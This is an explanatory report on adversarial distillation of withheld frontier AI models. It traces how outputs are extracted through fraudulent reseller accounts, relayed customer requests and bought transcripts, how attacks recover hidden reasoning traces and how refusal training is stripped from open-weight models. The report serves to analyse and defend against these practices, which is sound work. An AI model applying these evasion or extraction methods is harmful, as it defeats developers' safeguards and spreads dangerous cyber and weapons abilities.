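# Distillation, open weights and alignment removal: how far the path from a withheld frontier model has been traced

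## What the chain claims and what would count as evidence

The company that trains a large AI model decides who may use it. Usually it runs the model on its own computers and sells access, which lets it monitor customers' requests and the model's replies, and close accounts. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, restricted access further for its strongest models of 2026. It offered one only to chosen partners and sold another to the public with a block on subjects such as cyberattacks and biology.

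Decisions like these protect people only while the model's abilities stay under the company's control, and several developers now warn of a way around them. Another party could collect the model's replies, train its own model on them and publish that model for anyone to download. Someone could then modify the published model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Parts of this path are well documented, but it is much less clear whether anyone has followed all of it, starting from a model that its developer withheld.

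### The four links

A model's weights are the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that represent what it knows (CBS News, *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*). Developers of closed models keep the weights private, while developers of open-weight models publish them, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own hardware and alter it. The chain starts with a withheld model, which has private weights and at least some capabilities that the public cannot access.

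The first step is extraction, in which an outsider without the weights can put questions to the model, directly or through somebody who has access, and keep the replies. Developers count this traffic in exchanges, each consisting of a request and its reply. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers often hide this reasoning trace from users. The traces can contain information that the final answer leaves out, which makes them especially valuable as training data, according to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*.

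The next step is distillation, which CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, defines as prompting one model and using its responses to train another. The first model is called the teacher and the second the student. Anthropic acknowledges in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that developers routinely and legitimately distil their own large models into cheaper ones for customers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, uses the term "adversarial distillation" in its *Issue Brief* (2026) only for cases that often involve covert or indirect access and a breach of the teacher's terms of use. How much such a student learns depends partly on how many outputs its developer can collect and how much computing power the developer can use.

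One simple measure of the result is the share of the gap between student and teacher that distillation closes. If the student scores *s* on a test before distillation and *s′* afterwards, and the teacher scores *t*, the share is (*s′* − *s*) / (*t* − *s*). A student that rises from 40 to 60 against a teacher at 80 has closed half the gap. The share can be large even when the gain is small, since a student that rises from 78 to 79.5 against the same teacher has closed three quarters of the gap but gained only 1.5 points.

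The third link is publication of the student's weights. A person who downloads them gets the model's refusal training but not the developer's external safeguards. Refusal training makes the model itself decline harmful requests, and that behaviour is stored in the weights. External safeguards are the classifiers, monitoring and account controls that a developer runs around a hosted model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes how developers of closed frontier models often rely on both.

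The last step is alignment removal, in which someone modifies the published weights so that the model stops refusing requests. The term overstates the change, which need not affect the model's other trained values. The change also does not make the model more capable. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, makes this point in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, saying that people who do this remove refusals and add no new behaviour.

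If alignment removal adds no ability, any dangerous ability in the final model was already in the student, which either learned it from the teacher or got it some other way. The refusals removed in this last step are the student's, and they come from its own developer's safety training or from what it learned from the teacher's replies. If the student never learned to refuse, this step is unnecessary.

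### How Anthropic and OpenAI state the fear

Anthropic set out its version of the chain on 23 February 2026, in a post accusing three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. The company builds systems meant to stop people from using its models to develop bioweapons or carry out cyberattacks. It argued that models built by illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain those safeguards", and that the risk "multiplies" if their makers release them openly, because the capabilities then spread beyond any single government's control.

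OpenAI's statement dates from 20 November 2026, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. OpenAI expresses much the same worry, that a second model can learn advanced capabilities without inheriting the safeguards that govern their use in the first. Its example is an adversary who distils a model's cyber capabilities and then uses the copy in attacks the original would have refused to support.

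These chains differ slightly. In Anthropic's account, the safeguards are lost during distillation, so nobody has to remove them later. In OpenAI's illustration, the adversary is the one who uses the copy, so publication plays no part. The four-link path combines the two accounts and adds alignment removal. It would give the most people access to the withheld abilities, but it is also the hardest version to prove because it has the most steps that could fail.

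Anthropic's phrase "unlikely to retain" is also a prediction. Its post reports no test of how often any of the accused laboratories' models refuse harmful requests. The Frontier Model Forum was more careful in its opening lines the same day, writing that adversarial distillation can copy core capabilities "without necessarily replicating the accompanying safety measures".

Both companies also stand to gain if governments believe them. Their Chinese competitors sell cheaper models, many with open weights. Tom's Hardware cites a Mozilla estimate that the best open-weight models trail the leading closed American ones by just over four months. Semafor reported in *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) that in July the two companies were pressing the US government to treat distillation by Chinese firms as a national security threat, and that officials responded by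 threatening sanctions. Anthropic's February post discusses bioweapons and, within a few paragraphs, export controls on chips and the competitive advantage those controls are meant to preserve.

None of this makes the warning false. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, called the timing of the companies' appeals "very suspicious" but also thinks the companies have real safety concerns. Supporters of open weights have commercial interests too. CBS News reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July asking policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Since both sides have interests at stake, it makes sense to ask who could check each claim.

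### Three senses of "withheld"

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes model access as a spectrum, from systems a company keeps for internal use, through hosted services, to full public release. People use "withheld" for three quite different points on this spectrum, and Anthropic's recent models have been at all three.

In the strictest sense nobody outside the company can use the model. Claude Mythos Preview was roughly in this position from 24 February 2026, when Anthropic opened a first early version to its own staff, until 7 April. ("Roughly", because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model also mentions outside testers, some of them government organisations.)

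In a looser sense, a model is withheld if selected partners can use it but the public cannot. Anthropic decided against general release of Mythos Preview, mainly because the model could independently find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. It instead offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. The programme's public page, *Project Glasswing*, names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and mentions over 40 other organisations.

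In the loosest sense of "withheld", anyone can use the model, but safeguards block some of its answers. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, is an example. Separate classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers them instead. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some of these safeguards lifted, and is available only to a small group of approved users. In the more than 95% of sessions where no classifier intervenes, Anthropic says Fable 5 performs effectively as well as Mythos 5.

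The sense of "withheld" matters because distillation requires the teacher model's outputs. Outsiders cannot distil a model that no outsider can query. They could steal its weights, but that is a different crime with different defences. They might also learn from it indirectly, if its developer used it to train a public model and they then distilled that one, but somebody would then have to show that two distillations took place. If only partners have access, there are few possible sources, and all of them have signed terms. If the public has access behind safeguards, any customer can query the teacher, and so can anyone who can pass for one.

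The fear is most plausible in this last case. The safeguards block dangerous subjects, but a student model may not need dangerous replies to learn dangerous skills. OpenAI argues that a student trained on many of its models' harmless outputs about programming and defensive security may learn skills that are also useful for attacks. If that is right, a filter on topics withholds less than it appears to. Otherwise, a student could become a better programmer by training on the teacher's outputs and still not acquire what the developer was holding back.

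Dates alone can settle some claims. Anthropic's February post reports over 16 million exchanges between Claude and the three laboratories. None of these could have involved Mythos Preview, because its first version became available to Anthropic's staff the day after the post appeared. The teacher models were earlier versions of Claude, which Anthropic was selling to the public in other countries but not in China.

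### Five grades of evidence

Claims about the chain come from laboratories, newspapers, academic papers and company blogs, and they differ mainly in how much of the support an outsider can inspect. Five grades cover them:

- Published experiment. Somebody ran a test, described it, and named the models, so that others can repeat it. The Financial Times and the safety group Alice did this for alignment removal when they tested altered versions of Meta's and Google's open models, which then answered questions on biological weapons and malware, as The Irish Times reported in *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026).
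- A developer's statement about its own model. System cards belong here, and so does an internal OpenAI study that compared students with and without access to the teacher's exact reasoning traces. The developer is in the best position to know, and nobody else can check. Such a statement deserves more trust where it is awkward for the company, and OpenAI's study is partly so: after further training, OKDIARIO reports, the student with the exact traces kept its lead only at the largest computing budget tested.
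- Accusation from private logs. Anthropic's 16 million exchanges are the standard example. The company says that it attributed the traffic with high confidence, but the logs are not public. Even complete logs would mainly show what left the teacher, and what a laboratory did with the replies afterwards happened on its own machines.
- Inference from public behaviour. Researchers question two models and find suspicious similarities. One group found that the outputs of Moonshot's Kimi K3 resembled the hidden reasoning of two closed American models, and wrote that their work "cannot causally establish distillation", according to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?*.
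- No public evidence. Nobody has shown the link for the model in question. It may still have happened.

The grades are ordered by how far an outsider can check a claim, not by how likely it is to be true. An accusation based on private logs may be entirely correct. Each grade applies to a claim about one link and one set of models, never to a whole document. For example, the paper on Kimi K3 counts as a published experiment on whether outsiders can recover hidden reasoning, but only as an inference from public behaviour on whether Moonshot trained on any.

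Publication of weights hardly needs a grade, since anyone can go and look whether the download is there.

### Why links shown separately do not make a chain

Good evidence for each link, taken separately, does not show that anyone has completed the path. Anthropic's logs are evidence of extraction, and they concern Claude and three Chinese laboratories. OpenAI's study is evidence of distillation, but OpenAI trained the student models itself. The example of publication is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. The evidence of alignment removal comes from Financial Times tests on Meta's Llama 3.3 and Google's Gemma 3. Every item may be sound, but no model appears in more than one of them, and nobody in these examples has taken an ability from a withheld model and put it on the internet in a model without refusals.

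If some model has property P and some model has property Q, it does not follow that any one model has both. The separate findings show that the chain is possible and make it more probable, but they do not show that it happened.

The gpt-oss model also shows why a capable open model at the end of the chain proves little about how the chain began. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that, in OpenAI's own tests before release, gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model on practical biology knowledge relevant to weapons. OpenAI built gpt-oss and chose to publish it, so an open-weight model can have near-frontier ability without an outsider having distilled a closed one. Attributing a student model's ability to a particular teacher therefore requires the student's provenance, meaning the record of which data and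 teacher models went into it.

Evidence about one model can support a claim about another only if the link has been shown to hold for practically all models of that kind. Alignment removal comes close to meeting this standard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds safeguards much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, and the founder of the security company Mindgard told CBS News that "every open-weight model" has a version without refusals. He sells protection against such models, and "every" is probably an exaggeration. Still, when a new open-weight model is released, it is reasonable to expect a version without refusals to follow. No comparable rule covers distillation. If one student model learned to write better code from its teacher, that is only weak evidence that another student learned to break into networks from a different teacher.

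Suppose people suspect that an open-weight model descends from a withheld model. To use invented numbers, say there is an 80% chance that its developer obtained the withheld model's outputs, a 50% chance that the dangerous ability came across given those outputs, and a 95% chance that somebody can then remove the refusals. Publication is certain because the weights are already open. The whole chain then has a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.95, or 38%. Proving the removal step would raise that only to 40%. Proving that the ability came from the withheld model would raise it to 95%, because it would also prove that the developer had obtained the outputs. An end-to-end case, in which somebody has shown every link for the same models, therefore depends most on evidence of what the open-weight model learned and from which model.

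## How outputs are taken from restricted models

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A Chinese laboratory that wants Claude's replies in bulk therefore needs an intermediary. Much of what Anthropic has published about distillation describes who these intermediaries are and how they work.

### How the laboratories got access

The usual intermediary is a reseller, or "transfer station". It opens accounts with American developers under false identities, pays with fake or stolen cards or uses stolen credentials, and passes its own customers' requests through those accounts. Anthropic wrote in February that one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' traffic. Banning accounts one by one does little harm to such a business. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly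 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool, according to Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

DeepSeek and Xiaomi also sent requests through some of Alibaba's accounts, so an account alone does not show which laboratory made a request. Anthropic says it tries to identify the organisation behind the traffic so that it can act against the whole operation.

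Anthropic says DeepSeek also collected training data through its own customers. DeepSeek picked out people who were reaching its models through certain coding tools and silently sent some of their requests to Claude. These customers received Claude's answers, probably without knowing it, and DeepSeek saved the exchanges for training. Anthropic accuses Moonshot of the same practice. It says Xiaomi answered its customers with its own MiMo models, then replayed the saved conversations to Claude. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of one model partly to attract conversations worth replaying, because most of the traffic began just as the trial was ending.

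Relaying customers' requests gives a laboratory realistic questions as well as good answers. It should also make the traffic harder to recognise, because real requests do not look like the typical campaign Anthropic had described in February, in which variations on one prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. Relaying also exposed some customers' private information to Anthropic, which found working logins for a Russian government database among the requests that DeepSeek relayed, and names and company data from hundreds of Xiaomi's users.

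A laboratory can also obtain Claude's replies without querying Claude itself. Some resellers save their customers' conversations and sell the transcripts, and Anthropic says that SenseTime bought such transcripts from data vendors. Anthropic also says that MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company with no obvious links to its parent. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, so Anthropic concludes that it exists to collect conversations. That is plausible, but MiniMax could also be reselling popular American models to make money.

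Purchased transcripts are a problem for any developer that relies on restricting access, because checking who asks the questions does not control where the replies end up. The person asking may have been an ordinary user with no interest in training a model.

### The campaigns in numbers

In February, Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax through about 24,000 accounts. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that in June Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic's September report gives totals for five laboratories that add up to about 190 million exchanges, four fifths of them attributed to Alibaba.

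When a cell in the table has two entries, the first is from the February post and the second is from the September report, except in Alibaba's row.

| Laboratory | Dates | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts | Claude models targeted | Published basis of attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million | nearly 5,000 in one pool, plus a second pool; over 25,000 in the June accusation | Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | "high confidence", indicators not given |
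| Moonshot AI | before 23 February 2026; May to July 2026 | over 3.4 million; over 23 million | hundreds; 5,380 in one ten-day period | not named; mostly Opus | request metadata that matched senior staff's public profiles; "high confidence" |
| MiniMax | before 23 February 2026 | over 13 million | not given separately | not named, but it switched to a new model within 24 hours of release | request metadata, infrastructure, timing against its public product plans |
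| DeepSeek | before 23 February 2026; 14 days in July 2026 | over 150,000; over 12.1 million | not given separately | not named; Opus | request metadata traced to specific researchers; "high confidence" |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | over 3.4 million | 273 over ten days | Opus 4.8 and 4.6 | "high confidence", indicators not given |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | Opus class | "high confidence", indicators not given |
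| SenseTime | not given | not given | not given (it bought transcripts) | Opus class | "high confidence", indicators not given |

These totals are a poor basis for ranking the companies because they cover very different lengths of time. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges over fourteen days average about 860,000 a day, while Alibaba's 151 million over three full months average about 1.6 million a day. Alibaba's total is twelve times as large, but its daily rate is only about twice as high. Alibaba's June and September figures overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice.

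The number of exchanges is also a rough measure of training data, because one exchange can be a complete answer to a hard question or one small step in a long programming task. Most of the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Zhipu over one ten-day period were used to clean up text that Zhipu had already collected.

The growth since February is probably real, but its size is uncertain because Anthropic strengthened its detection in the meantime and may have caught traffic it would previously have missed. OpenAI, which acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week in 2026, also saw the activity increase significantly over the summer, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

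### Other accusers, and the replies

Google and OpenAI made similar accusations in February. According to Fox News, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek employees had used third-party routers and masking techniques to get around its geographic restrictions. Google described campaigns of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at copying the reasoning of its Gemini models, and blamed both private companies and state-aligned actors.

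The US government followed on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, the US signals intelligence, cybersecurity and federal police agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI) published a longer account in a joint advisory under the title *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

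The agencies go further than the companies' accounts. They accuse another laboratory, StepFun, date the campaigns back to at least late 2024, and judge that the Chinese government was probably aware of them. They also say that, to limit costs and avoid interruptions, the laboratories bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among developers, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one.

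Most usefully, the agencies identify which teacher models were used to train which student models. They say MiniMax used several Claude and Gemini models for its M2, and StepFun used Claude and GPT models for its Step 4. No single American developer could have compiled this list from its own logs. But the entries give only model names and skills, without supporting records, and some of the details are odd. The teachers listed for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 "between late 2024 and mid-2025" include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. R1 came out early that year, so GPT-5 can only have helped to train a later version of it. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model.

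The advisory is also not fully independent of the companies. Anthropic has been sharing technical indicators with the authorities since at least February, and OpenAI has given the government its findings too. Both companies and the agencies name DeepSeek and Moonshot, but they may agree partly because they relied on the same logs. Still, it seems unlikely that all of them are wrong that the extraction took place.

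China's foreign ministry called the White House's characterisation "slander", according to an Ars Technica report cited by the website 4o4 AI. Moonshot denied in July that distillation had produced its Kimi K3 model, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Both statements predate the September reports and so do not address them. Moonshot's denial also covers only how Kimi K3 was made, and a company could relay its customers' requests to Claude without using the replies to build that model.

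### What the logs can establish

A developer records the requests that reach its servers, so it knows their number, timing and content. Anthropic's counts are probably reliable as counts.

Who sent the requests has to be inferred, and the evidence is stronger in some cases than in others. In February, Anthropic said it relied mainly on network addresses, request metadata, and reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. The case against DeepSeek was particularly specific because Anthropic traced accounts to individual researchers. The September report claims high confidence but gives much less of the basis for it, which is unfortunate because its numbers are by far the largest.

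The purpose of the requests is harder to determine from the logs. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is roughly 850 per account, or one every hundred seconds, day and night. No person types that many requests, and the three agencies list round-the-clock use without idle periods among their warning signs, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). But legitimate software that calls a model automatically can reach the same rate. The volume becomes suspicious when combined with other facts, such as false identities and requests for the kind of output a laboratory would want for training.

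The developer usually cannot see whether the laboratory then trained on the replies. Anthropic nevertheless states as fact that Alibaba used the transcripts to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, without explaining how it knows. It may know because the laboratories also gave Claude some of their engineering work. Anthropic says SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. If so, Anthropic's logs contain at least a partial record of the training. That record would be much better evidence than a count of exchanges, and outsiders could judge it if Anthropic published a redacted excerpt.

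Measuring how much the replies helped would require comparing the student with a version trained without them. Even a complete record of the training run would not be enough. The agencies name twelve teachers for DeepSeek and eighteen for Moonshot. With so many teachers, plus each laboratory's own research, the contribution of any one teacher is very hard to isolate.

### Why hidden reasoning is worth so much

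Several of these campaigns specifically targeted Claude's reasoning traces. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls such traces a prime target because they reflect how a model reaches its final output. If a teacher model solves a difficult mathematics problem, its final answer may be a single number, from which a student model can learn little about solving the next problem. The trace might contain the choice of method, a mistake and the check that exposed it. A laboratory can train its student to reproduce this whole worked example.

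Laboratories also collect the teacher's judgements. Anthropic reported in February that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria, which made Claude act as a reward model. In reinforcement learning, a student attempts a task many times, a reward model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the student towards those that score well. Grades like these allow the student to be trained without a human marker, although they do not show it how to solve the task.

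Because reasoning traces are valuable, developers hide them or show customers only a summary. In August, independent researchers reported that they had recovered hidden reasoning from OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models, though they could not repeat their attacks after the companies had acknowledged the report. OpenAI also faced a real campaign in July, with 16,000 extraction requests from over 4,000 users, and said that people associated with Moonshot were at its core. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI described the attempts as "not necessarily successful" and was unsure whether a single actor was behind them all.

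Both companies have since tightened their defences. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API customers from altering the part of a conversation before Claude's reasoning. According to *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, by the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI trained its newest models to refuse requests for their reasoning, added classifiers on inputs and outputs, and tied each piece of hidden reasoning to the conversation that produced it.

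OpenAI published test results for its defences in November 2026. It used six attacker models, which automatically adapted their attempts to its models' responses. OpenAI reported that attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded on average 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the updated ones. For reasoning from the request in progress, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

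That is a large improvement, but both the model and its safeguards differ in this comparison. OKDIARIO reports that OpenAI is also adding some of the new protections to GPT-6 Astra. Testing that model before and after the addition would isolate their effect. The results also come from OpenAI itself.

A low average can also mislead, because attackers can drop the attempts that fail and repeat those that work. Anthropic describes a laboratory that made over twelve thousand trial requests for Claude's reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority, and the laboratory built a larger campaign on the few that had worked. Even when the average is 0.2%, one method may work reliably, and an attacker like this needs only one.

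The agencies recommend going further by secretly making replies to suspected distillers less useful. Providers could vary their answers, limit the depth of reasoning or switch these users to a weaker model, Help Net Security reports. This might well frustrate a laboratory, but it would also give worse service to honest customers suspected by mistake, who would have no way of finding out.

No defence of hidden reasoning protects the final answers, which customers pay to see. A student can still learn from those.

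### Models without general access

Every teacher model Anthropic names in these campaigns was on sale to the public somewhere. So were the teacher models the agencies list for DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun, except gpt-oss-20b, which is free to download. These reports therefore contain no example of outputs taken from a model that its developer had withheld from general release.

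Anthropic wrote in September that it had not observed distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, the two models it offers only to selected users. Anthropic is in the best position to know, but the statement also reflects well on its decision to restrict the models, and it covers only what Anthropic noticed. If an approved partner's staff saved their conversations and passed them on, those conversations would look like normal, authorized use in Anthropic's logs.

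Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through a partner's stolen login would show that the restrictions could fail, but not that the model had been distilled. To distil it, the intruder would also have to save enough replies to train a student model. A public case would need evidence of both the access and the saved replies.

Claude Fable 5 comes closest to a restricted model, since its safeguards withhold some abilities from the public. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. This does not match Anthropic's account. Anthropic names Opus as Moonshot's main target and says that only one of its distillation cases involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. That case seems to be Zhipu's, since Anthropic says Zhipu tried to extract Fable's cyber skills and gave up. The agencies may have had other evidence, such as a reseller's records, or they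 may be mistaken.

Even if the agencies are right, the data might not include what Anthropic was withholding. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a question, Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that was already on general sale, answers instead.

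## What a student model learns from its teacher

A laboratory that has collected millions of Claude's replies still has to use them to train a better model. There are several training methods, and they require different information from the teacher. The original method requires information that a customer who pays for text does not receive.

### Three ways to train a student

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token it could write next, and converts these scores into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used the name "distillation" for training a student to match all of a teacher's probabilities, including those of unlikely options. They worked on images and speech, but the same formulas apply to text. The probability of option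 *i* is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the option's logit and T is a setting called temperature, normally 1. Raising T flattens the probabilities and brings out differences between the unlikely options. *Distilling Word Embeddings* (2015) gives a small example with three options, to which the teacher assigns 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01. The last two numbers are so close that they hardly affect training. At a temperature of 3 the probabilities become 0.64, 0.22 and 0.14, and the student can learn that the second option is more plausible than the third.

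The student computes its own probabilities at the same temperature, and training brings them closer to the teacher's. The usual measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where p stands for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's. It is zero when the two are identical. Hinton and colleagues actually minimised the cross-entropy, −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ, but this differs from the KL divergence only by an amount that the student cannot change, so the training is the same. If they knew the correct answers, they added a second term that rewarded the student for giving them. They also multiplied the first term by T², because its influence on training otherwise shrinks as the temperature rises.

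The small probabilities contain a lot of information. Hinton and colleagues trained a large network to recognise handwritten digits, and it made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network made 146 errors after ordinary training and 74 when it also learned to match the large network's probabilities. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, once they had corrected a single number that made it answer "3" too rarely. They chose the correction using the test images, which inflates the result somewhat. The student had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits, such as a small chance that a 2 was a 3.

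This result casts doubt on whether filtering a subject out of a teacher's replies can protect the related ability. But the task was very simple, and the student had access to the teacher's probabilities.

An outsider usually has only the text and must use another method, fine-tuning on the teacher's replies. For a request x and a reply made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the training minimises

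L = −Σₙ log q(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

This is again a cross-entropy. It is small when the student assigns a high probability to each token the teacher wrote, given everything before it.

An outsider with enough of the teacher's text can approximate the original method, because each reply is a random draw from the teacher's probabilities. If the developer samples replies at a temperature of 1, L averaged over very many replies equals the KL divergence between teacher and student plus a constant. The approximation is inefficient, since each reply shows only one option at every step instead of the probabilities of all of them. This is probably one reason why laboratories want millions of exchanges.

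The third method is reinforcement learning with the teacher as grader. The student writes its own answer y, the teacher gives it a grade r(x, y), and training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(q‖q₀)

Here E is the average over the student's own answers, q₀ is the student before this stage, and β sets a penalty for drifting too far from q₀. Developers often include the penalty because, without it, a student can find odd answers that earn high grades without being good.

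A grade is only a short piece of text, so an outsider can use this method too. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of doing so with Claude. OpenAI's revised usage policies, in force since 20 November 2026, forbid customers from using its models to grade, rank or select data for building a rival model, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026).

Reinforcement learning gives a student model little to learn from when a long answer receives only one grade. *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025) describes a hybrid method from the AI company Thinking Machines, in which the student writes the answer and the teacher's probabilities provide a correction at every token. The training minimises the reverse divergence, KL(q‖p), on the student's own text. This uses computing power much more efficiently than reinforcement learning, but outsiders who receive only text cannot use it,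 because they would need the teacher's probability for each token the student wrote.

### How much of the gap a student closes

The share of the gap closed, which is the student's gain divided by its original distance from the teacher, puts the results of all these methods on one scale. In an invented example, a student scores 30 on a test and its teacher scores 80. After training on the teacher's replies, the student scores 55, so it has closed (55 − 30) / (80 − 30), or half of the gap. If the laboratory trains another copy of the student for just as long on textbooks and that copy scores 45, the teacher's replies account for only 10 of the 25 points gained, or a fifth of the original gap. Without the second copy, the laboratory would also credit the teacher with the 15 points that the student could have gained from textbooks.

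Students in published studies close widely different shares of the performance gap with their teachers. Hinton and colleagues' student for digit recognition closed 72 errors of a 79-error gap, or 91%. Their student for speech recognition captured about 86% of the improvement that a group of ten models achieved over a single one. They also mention another team's speech student, which closed only 28% of the gap. Size may explain part of the difference, since Hinton and colleagues' speech student was as large as each of the ten models that taught it, while the other team's was smaller than its teacher.

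*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that an open model closed 71.1% of the gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a set of chemical weapons tasks after training on a newer Claude model's outputs. This result bears directly on the transfer of dangerous abilities, the step that worries developers most. If the newer model does better on these tasks than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the student closed a smaller share of the gap to its actual teacher.

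### The limits of imitation

Early attempts to copy chatbots by training on their replies were disappointing. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned small open models on replies from ChatGPT. Human raters thought the students' output was competitive with ChatGPT's, but more targeted tests showed that the students had closed little of the gap on tasks that the collected replies did not cover well. The students had picked up ChatGPT's confident, orderly style, which the raters had apparently mistaken for ability.

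The finding is still a good reason not to judge a student by how it sounds, but it is a poor guide to what distillation can do in 2026, because the students were weak by today's standards and ChatGPT's replies at the time contained no long reasoning traces. Later work suggests that the content of the training text matters a great deal, sometimes more than the strength of the model that wrote it.

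*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter teacher trained to write explanations that help a student learn. Students trained on its raw outputs did better than students trained on carefully edited reasoning traces from much larger models. A model that solves hard problems may skip steps that a weaker student needs, and a small model can learn to include them.

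A laboratory therefore does not necessarily need the strongest teacher, or a withheld one, to improve its student's reasoning.

A student can also learn more from a text than the text's subject suggests. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports that students picked up behaviour relevant to standard tests from number sequences written by a teacher, even though no human reader would have found the tests' subject matter in the numbers.

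This may be a form of what Cloud and colleagues called "subliminal learning" in 2025, in which a student acquires a teacher's traits from data unrelated to those traits. They did not observe it when teacher and student came from different base models. If a Chinese laboratory trains its own base model on Claude's replies, the model should therefore learn mainly from what the replies contain.

### OpenAI's test of cyber skills

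OpenAI hides its models' reasoning traces partly to stop others from acquiring the models' cyber skills, and it ran an internal study to test whether this helps. A teacher in the same class as GPT-6 Astra did programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI then trained two copies of the same student on the results. One received the exact traces, and the other received what users normally see, which includes only a summary of the reasoning.

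After this fine-tuning, both copies went through a light round of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. OpenAI tested them on two security benchmarks, SEC-bench Pro and ExploitBench. ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as web browser components. The scores below are percentages reported by 日本時事新聞 from OpenAI's charts. The inference budget is the amount of text a model may produce on a task, counted in weighted tokens.

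| Training completed | Inference budget | Benchmark | Student given summaries | Student given exact traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | largest tested | ExploitBench | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| Fine-tuning | largest tested | SEC-bench Pro | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | about 520,000 tokens, the largest tested | ExploitBench | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | about 520,000 tokens, the largest tested | SEC-bench Pro | 30.6 | 38.4 |
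| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | about 16,000 tokens | ExploitBench | 18.0 | 13.6 |

The student models started out identical and differed in how much of the teacher's reasoning they saw, so the reasoning traces probably caused the difference between them. The teacher had been doing defensive tasks, but its traces made the student better at exploiting flaws, which supports OpenAI's argument that harmless work can teach skills useful for attacks.

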